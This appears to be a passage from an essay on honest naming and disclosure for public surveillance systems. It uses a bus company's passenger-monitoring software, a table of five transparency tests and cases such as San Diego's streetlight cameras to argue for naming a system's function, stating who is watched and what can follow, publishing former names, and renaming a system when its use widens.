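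Even accurate announcements can reassure people about the wrong thing. After the reports of stalking, Flock announced that it would delete data after seven days by default, lock out users who made suspicious searches and require a case code for each search, except in emergencies. The data scientist Andrew Wheeler, whom City Journal cites, points out that deleting old data doesn't stop a stalker from searching for the same person repeatedly. He would keep the data longer but require the police to get a warrant to search past records. A department that advertised only the seven-day limit would be accurately describing a safeguard that does little to prevent the abuse people were worried about.

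### Five practical tests

The table applies five tests to the bus software. Evidence can show that a fact affects people's opinions, but the duty to tell them that fact always rests on an ethical argument.

| Test | The bus software | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the function before the purpose | "Passenger Behaviour Alerts", with the attacks on drivers in the next sentence | Ethical argument, with some evidence |
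| State who is watched and what can follow | All passengers, who could face a ban or a call to the police | Evidence |
| Check whether support survives a full description | A survey experiment before the company buys the software | Evidence |
| Publish former names | "Formerly Rider Care" in every public document | Ethical argument and case histories |
| Rename the system when its use widens | A new name if the software starts to look for people who haven't paid | Ethical argument and case histories |

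The case for putting a monitoring system's function first in its name is that people can check the function, and it usually changes less than the purpose. Experiments provide some support. Mentioning a purpose such as fighting terrorism raised approval by around 10 points, which gives officials a motive to put the purpose in the name. But nobody seems to have tested whether a functional name helps people understand a system better. Some names also only appear to describe a function. American police use the name "drone first responder" for a drone that flies to emergencies, which may suggest medical help, although the drone mainly films the scene.

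The evidence is stronger for stating who is watched and what can happen to them as a result. Approval of a Russian data archive fell by 24 points when people learned that somebody could be punished for joining a protest. A name is usually too short to include these facts, so they belong in the first sentence of any announcement, ballot question or poll.

To find out whether people still support the software when it is fully described, the bus company could survey three random groups of 1,000 residents. The first would read only the name "Rider Care", the second would read "Rider Care" with a full description, and the third would read "Passenger Behaviour Alerts" with the same description. The margin of error on each comparison would be about 4.4 percentage points. Suppose support was 62% in the first group and 48% in the second. The company could then cite the 48% as support for its software,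 but not the 62%. If support in the third group was also about 48%, the pleasant name would have little effect on people who knew the facts, and the company's main task would be to make sure everyone knew them. Supporters and critics should agree on the description beforehand, because either side could bias the result by choosing which true details to include.

Publishing a system's former names takes almost no work, and it would have helped anyone looking for the results of Britain's Homicide Prediction Project. The New York police already do something similar with their policies. NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026) includes a dated table of revisions, so readers can see when the police last changed the policy and why. A list of former names could go in the same table. Some secret investigations would need an exception, but a system that the public already knows about would rarely qualify.

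Renaming a system when its use widens is the hardest test to apply, because somebody has to decide when a new use is different enough to need a new name. San Diego installed more than 3,000 "smart streetlights" with cameras and sensors, saying they would save energy and help manage traffic and parking. It later emerged that the police had used the footage to investigate crimes. After a backlash, the mayor had the cameras and sensors switched off in September 2020 until the city had a law to govern them, according to Cities Today. *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the council dropped the city's surveillance cameras in November 2026. Nobody can tell whether a more honest name would have changed either decision.

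"Streetlight cameras" would have been more accurate from the start and would have remained so when the police began to use the footage. The name TraceTogether also stayed accurate when its use changed. A functional name therefore needs changing less often, but it can hide a new use because it remains accurate. Officials would still have to announce the new use and ask for permission, whether or not they changed the name.
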